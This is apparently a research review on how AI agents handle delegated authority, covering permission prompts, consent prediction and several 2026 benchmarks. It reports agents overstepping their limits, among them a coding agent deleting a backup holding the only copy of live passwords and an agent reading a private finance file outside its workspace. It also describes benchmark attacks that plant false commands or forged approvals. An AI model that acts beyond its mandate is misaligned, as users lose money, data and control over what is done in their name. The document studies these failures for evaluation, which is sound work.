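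Tapping "approve" without reading the prompt usually still counts as approval, but it can't cover what the prompt concealed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links uninformative prompts to 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. In one, the agent asked to run a routine-looking setup script, and approval allowed whatever code the script contained to run. A prompt that says only "Complete booking?" has the same fault if the booking is non-refundable.

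*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an interruption budget to test whether they can ask fewer but more valuable questions. It also weighs how demanding and how justified each question is. Comparing six fares, for example, demands more of the user than choosing a window or aisle seat. A budget would encourage an agent to save its questions for important choices. This works well for choices within the agent's mandate, but if opening a credit card is outside it, an agent that has used up its questions still needs permission and has to decline or wait.

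Another way is to replace the prompts with an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Anthropic made this the default for its programming agent on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

Such a check may well prevent more harm than a tired person would, but an action can be safe without being permitted. A credit card from a reputable airline is safe, for example, but the traveller hasn't asked for it. If she chose the automatic setting after reading what it did, her choice could widen the agent's mandate, but if the provider changed the default and she never noticed, it is much harder to say she granted anything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only a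 choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer over which users have little or no control.

### A user who wants no questions

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who accept the risk of a "YOLO mode", which allows every action, because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports.

A broad standing mandate can give such a user most of what she wants. The traveller might write, "Arrange my travel, up to $3,000 a trip. Choose the flights, fares and hotels yourself, and don't ask me about them." This authorizes the agent to buy nonrefundable fares and shows that she puts a high dollar value on not being interrupted. If c is $50 instead of $5, an average loss of $20 no longer justifies a question, so the agent should buy the fare. She has accepted the risk that the guess is wrong, just as she would by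 giving a human assistant the same instruction.

The mandate still doesn't cover the credit card. Because she has asked not to be consulted, the agent should decline the card and perhaps mention it in a monthly summary. She will miss some offers she would have liked, but her request doesn't authorize the agent to accept them.

A standing mandate also can't cover her brother's seat, or a commission that the provider hasn't told her about. The law requires express authority for some serious acts, such as giving away her property under many American powers of attorney. A mandate can also become outdated when circumstances change. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites researchers' warning that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. An agent that learns of such a change should check with the traveller, even if she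 told it not to ask.

The traveller's quick approvals don't entitle the agent to grant itself a mandate like this. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when they were short of time, so their approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. After a long run of quick approvals, the agent has good reason to offer the traveller a standing mandate, which she can accept, narrow or refuse.

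### Is a predicted permission a permission?

Some researchers want to reduce permission prompts by predicting the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues) presents a system that estimates whether someone would let an agent share a piece of personal data, such as a passport number, with a particular online tool.

They began by asking 205 American adults to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data for tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share", "share but ask me next time", "don't share but ask me next time" or "never share". A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

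The prediction system gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, some demographic facts and their attitudes to AI and privacy. A second model, like those that recommend films, adds predictions based on people who made similar choices. Together the models correctly predicted 85.1% of the decisions in the test. When the researchers kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests, so users would still have to decide the rest.

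People had allowed about 69% of the requests in the test data, so a system that always answered yes would have scored about 69%. Wu and colleagues' system scored 66.9% without any of a person's earlier decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks. But the full system also allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had said they would never allow, and sharing information such as a passport number can't be undone.

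These scores exclude the answers that matter most for authority, because Wu and colleagues tested the system only on "always" and "never" and dropped every answer that included "ask me next time". On average, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7% of the time. In the other cases, which were more than half, they decided about one request and kept the next decision for themselves. A system could correctly predict a participant's next answer and, by acting on it, still make a decision that the participant had expressly reserved.

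Predicting that a user would allow something therefore does not give an agent permission to do it, but the prediction can help the agent apply permission the user has already given. If the traveller tells her agent to handle routine data requests as she would, her instruction gives it permission, and it can use predictions of her choices to follow that instruction. A predicted refusal is useful even without such an instruction, because it gives the agent a reason to hold back. Wu and colleagues would let users overrule the system and send uncertain requests to them.

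A system that learns from people's decisions can also learn their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A good assistant would tell them that the task didn't need the data, even if it correctly predicted that they would agree to share it.

### What people want to hand over

People's willingness to delegate varies widely by task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, between April and July 2026. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, ranging from finding recipes to managing emotional distress. Each person considered one scenario from every area and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

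Participants wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average amount they wanted to delegate was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI, had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money, and less when they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

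The travel result doesn't show how many people would let an agent buy a flight on its own. The five travel scenarios included packing lists, commuting routes and restaurant suggestions as well as bookings, and participants judged imaginary agents.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale from no automation to full automation hides differences in execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Execution is how much of the task the AI performs. Collaboration is how far the person stays involved, and leadership is how far the AI directs the work. Authority concerns whether the person must still approve important actions or can veto them. Someone could let an agent plan a whole trip and fill in every form without her help, but still decide herself whether to pay. One participant wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to get approval before confirming any.

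The evidence about authority is the weakest of the four. The survey had direct questions about execution, collaboration and leadership, but none about who should give final approval. The researchers identified authority from open answers about how the AI should do the task, which they collected only from people who wanted it to do at least a little. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration and 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task; some included both. Only 8.8% explicitly mentioned keeping a right to review, choose, approve or overrule.

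That is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that participants often wanted to keep final authority. But it doesn't show that the other 91% were ready to give it up, because nobody asked them. Someone who writes "find me the cheapest flight and book it" in a survey may assume she will see the flight before she pays.

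## Do today's agents stay within the authority they were given?

In 2026, several groups of researchers gave agents limited instructions and checked whether they kept to them. These tests examined how agents use the authority they are given, which survey answers can't show. The agents often went beyond their instructions, but the results are hard to interpret because an agent can overstep for different reasons that look the same from outside.

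### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the traveller writes "find me a flight to Lisbon for the wedding", and her agent buys one. It may have misread the request and taken "find" to include buying. It may have understood that she wanted only a search, but bought the ticket because it wrongly predicted she would be pleased. Or it may have understood the request, correctly predicted that she would choose this ticket, and treated the prediction as permission.

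A test that only counts unrequested purchases would not distinguish between causes that need different remedies. Clearer instructions would help an agent that misunderstands what it is allowed to do, and more information about the traveller would help one that predicts her choices badly. But more information might make an agent that treats correct predictions as permission overstep more often, because it would have more correct predictions to act on.

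A test can isolate this last failure only if the instruction clearly doesn't cover an action and the person would have approved the action if asked. Most of the 2026 tests fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The models had to choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Asking for permission is different from asking for a fact. If a user tells an agent to move "the final report" and two files have that name, the agent needs to know which one the user means. An agent about to delete a file permanently may know every relevant fact and still need the user's permission.

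Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently, and at least two of them agreed on 149. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the majority most often, at 73.4%, and GPT-OSS-20B least often, at 50.6%. A model that always asked for permission would have scored 47.7%.

The models differed mainly in how often they acted when the students would have stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 54.8% of those cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 40.3% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 20.2%. The rate of the opposite mistake, holding back when the students would have acted, ranged only from 19.4% to 29.0%.

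Some models also confused refusing with asking for permission. Three OpenAI models gave reasons for 146 refusals, and two other models that read those reasons both classed 41 of the refusals as being about missing permission. An agent that makes this mistake abandons a task it might have been able to continue by asking. "Ask for a missing fact" was the students' majority answer in only eight scenarios, and "refuse" in only one, so the benchmark can't rank the models on those answers.

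A good score doesn't show that a model responds to the right features of a case. To demonstrate this, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for risky words and signs of missing information. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But it changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect, such as whether the user can undo the action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the best-scoring model, yet raising the stakes never changed how often it chose to act.

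The models then carried out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often than it had chosen to when judging them. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% of cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The list of possible answers in the first exercise may have made models more likely to choose asking, but the two exercises also differed in several other ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, a model's answers about when it should ask are a poor guide to when it will ask.

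### Overstepping under ordinary pressure

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can exceed its authority without causing any further harm. In its example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several emails and deletes a few others, which turn out to be unimportant.

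AuthorizationBench is a set of 286 tasks in simulated workplaces, shops and homes, built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding an instruction. The cases come from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and particular actions that would exceed the instruction. The agent can always finish without taking those actions, but nothing prevents it from taking them.

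Every task contains one of 14 triggers that might lead an agent to overstep its authority. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, such as a phrase with two plausible meanings or an old instruction that no longer applies. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings, such as an urgent message next to the one the user asked about, or a colleague with no authority who makes an extra step sound reasonable. Two of these nine are attacks, in which someone plants a false command or a forged approval.

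Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort, using three software frameworks for running agents. The agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. In one task, a user asked for a sales target stored in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

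Even when agents completed their tasks, they overstepped their limits in 19.1% of runs. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping. More capable models don't necessarily overstep less. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits.

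In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped their authority more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone was trying to manipulate them (17.6%). In another 91 pairs, they overstepped about as often whether or not the extra action would cause direct harm. Over a third of all the oversteps were in tasks without such harm, so testing only for direct harm would have missed them.

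Zhang and colleagues built every task around a pressure to overstep, and found that agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often agents overstep in a normal week, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. It may also be too low for the situations tested, because the researchers counted only actions they had listed in advance.

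Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not explain the whole difference, since an agent that asks may be more careful in other ways. The simulated user was also unusually firm, because the language model playing her was instructed to refuse any action on the list that the agent proposed.

### When the user states the limits

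In one test, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was casually asked to tidy a folder that contained project files, some junk, and a backup holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. It deleted everything, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the junk and asked about the rest. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of behaviour on harmless requests, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. A fixed set of rules checked the record of each run for actions outside the permitted scope.

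To score an agent, the researchers had to define what the user permitted. If the prompt includes that definition, the agent only has to follow it, and the test doesn't measure whether the agent can work out the limits from an ordinary request. The researchers therefore ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code twice, once with a statement of what the user consented to and once without it. The table shows how often each model took at least one out-of-scope action.

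| Model running in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

These scenarios were probably especially sensitive to the wording. In the larger set, where the files, distractions and style of the request also varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

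Pochampally found a similar pattern. When a written policy determined whether to act or ask, the three models tested were right at least 97% of the time. Agents seem much better at following written limits than at inferring them from a brief request, which suggests that misreading the mandate explains a good deal of overstepping. Writing limits down is therefore worthwhile, but listing everything an agent must leave alone requires much of the thinking the user hoped to delegate.

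How often an agent oversteps can depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself, so someone choosing a personal agent would learn little about this from the model's name alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing.

Sometimes an instruction doesn't settle a choice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences determine an action and when they don't. If the traveller says she likes direct flights and low prices, she hasn't said how much more she would pay to avoid a connection. An agent that buys the direct flight "because you prefer it" has made that trade-off itself but attributed it to her.

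### Eighteen actions in one day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether setting rules in advance helped people control an agent better. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day that included email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards.

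The day's stated goals required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven overreached. The agent sought to call the airport to confirm the flight, buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, and permanently delete an old timesheet. It also sought to post publicly that the user was travelling and to read her bank transactions and private messages.

One group had to approve or deny every action. In a second group, a model let eight required actions through and asked people about the other ten actions, including all seven that overreached. The remaining participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

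The rules didn't reduce overreach. People who set them blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed everything and 53.9% for people who had a model's help. The difference between the rules group and the group that reviewed everything was statistically reliable, but the difference from the group with a model's help wasn't after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan later added people to the rules group without random assignment, but leaving them out gave a similar result.

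People set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for later. When the agent then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed everything. Only 10 of 35 people chose a "never" rule for private data, although it would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones. The others may have thought it sensible to keep the choice open because they couldn't know what would come up that day.

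The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But including the time spent choosing rules, people took about 129 seconds, which wasn't reliably less than the 142 seconds it took to review everything. "Never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the day's goals required.

"Overreach" here means going beyond the day's goals, not acting without permission. Someone who reads and approves a request to buy insurance has authorized the purchase, even though it wasn't part of the original task. In the rules group, participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and an "allow" rule covered the other 15. So the rules failed to keep the agent to its original task, but the agent remained under its users' control.

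Some of these approvals may not have reflected what people wanted. In 56 cases, the agent asked people in the rules group to approve an overreaching action that they had earlier said it should never take, and they approved 24 of these requests. The details in the prompt may have changed their minds, or they may have tapped "allow" without much thought. No real money or messages were at risk, which may have made people less careful.

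The approvals also make the simulated user in AuthorizationBench look unrealistically strict. She refused every listed action that an agent proposed, but even the strictest of Yan's groups approved two in five. Asking real users would still leave the decision to them, but would probably prevent fewer of the extra actions.

### What users report

Tests with prepared scenarios can miss failures that nobody thought to include. To find out what users complain about, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. One researcher read posts from each forum until finding 15 that described an agent mishandling a delegated task. The team drew up categories of failure from these 120 posts, then had GPT-5.1 search increasingly large samples for types they had missed.

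The resulting taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups. GPT-5.1 then applied it to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13.0%, acting outside the task 7.5%, and taking a consequential step without asking 4.2%. Only 1.2% of the reported failures were unnecessary requests for permission, though people may not bother to post about them.

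These shares don't show how common each failure is. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each one examples of five failures. There was almost no relation between how often people on Reddit reported a type of failure and how many participants had experienced it. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, so the worst ones may be missing from the posts. Several of the forums focus on programming, and people who use agents for travel or family errands may run into different problems.

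The categories describe what an agent did but not why. An agent that acted outside its task could have misread the request or wrongly predicted what the user would like. A user who was pleased with the result would have little reason to complain, so this method will tend to miss agents that treat correct predictions as permission.

### Who decides where a mandate ends?

Language models wrote AuthorizationBench's tasks and the lists of actions that would exceed each instruction, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also judged the runs. Two people reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks and thought nearly all 35 were well designed. Another person checked 100 runs and agreed with the model's judgment in 97 of them about whether the agent had overstepped.

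That agreement is reassuring about whether an agent took a listed action, but less so about whether the list set the right limit. In one disputed run, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tier. The human reviewer thought this exceeded the instruction, while the model treated the extra details as harmless context.

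People often disagree about an agent's limits when nobody has set them in advance. The three students who labelled DelegationBench reached only moderate agreement on whether an agent should act (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of a model's disagreements with the students may therefore be due to hard cases rather than mistakes.

Fixed rules can also flag acceptable behavior. A person reviewed a sample of 50 runs from the study of coding agents and found that about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were acceptable. All of these false alarms came from one type of scenario, so they should be easier to correct than scattered errors.

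All three benchmarks use invented users, so a researcher can specify that a user wanted only a search but can't find out whether she would have welcomed a purchase. The tests are therefore better at detecting when an agent exceeds its written limits than at checking whether it correctly predicted what the user wanted.

### When the prediction is right

AuthorizationBench can't isolate cases where an agent treats a correct prediction of approval as permission. Its simulated user refuses every listed action, so any prediction of approval is wrong. The study of coding agents has a similar problem, because hardly anyone would approve deleting their only copy of important passwords.

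DelegationBench comes closest to testing this, with 12 pairs of scenarios that differ only in what the user requested. In one pair, the agent considers moving a meeting to resolve a conflict. One user wrote "Move Project Sync to 3 PM", and the other wrote "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find". Moving the meeting would be equally useful to both, but only the first user asked for it.

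Every model chose to act less often when the user hadn't requested the action, by 78 to 100 percentage points. So when models judge a proposed action, they seldom treat its usefulness as permission. But the pairs come from only three families of scenarios, and the models asked less often when they had to act rather than judge a proposed action. The test also doesn't establish what the user would have approved, so it can't show whether models would treat a correct prediction of approval as permission.

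The students were more lenient than the models. In 8 of the 12 cases where the user hadn't requested the action, most students still thought the agent should take it. They may have read "review my calendar" as an invitation to fix problems, or assumed that the user would be glad if the agent acted. If they assumed the latter, a model that treated a likely wish as permission would score better for agreeing with them.

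Yan's experiment shows how often the conditions for this mistake might arise. A scripted agent asked 109 people whether it could call the airport, which wasn't part of the day's goals, and 98 approved. An agent that predicted approval would have been right about 90% of the time. But the scripted agent asked first, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real one would have called without asking.

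To test whether better prediction makes agents overstep more often, researchers could first ask real users which extra actions they would approve. They would then give two agents the same narrow instruction, but give only one of them a detailed record of the user's past choices. If the agent with the record took more of the actions the user would have approved but hadn't requested, better prediction would be making it overstep more often.
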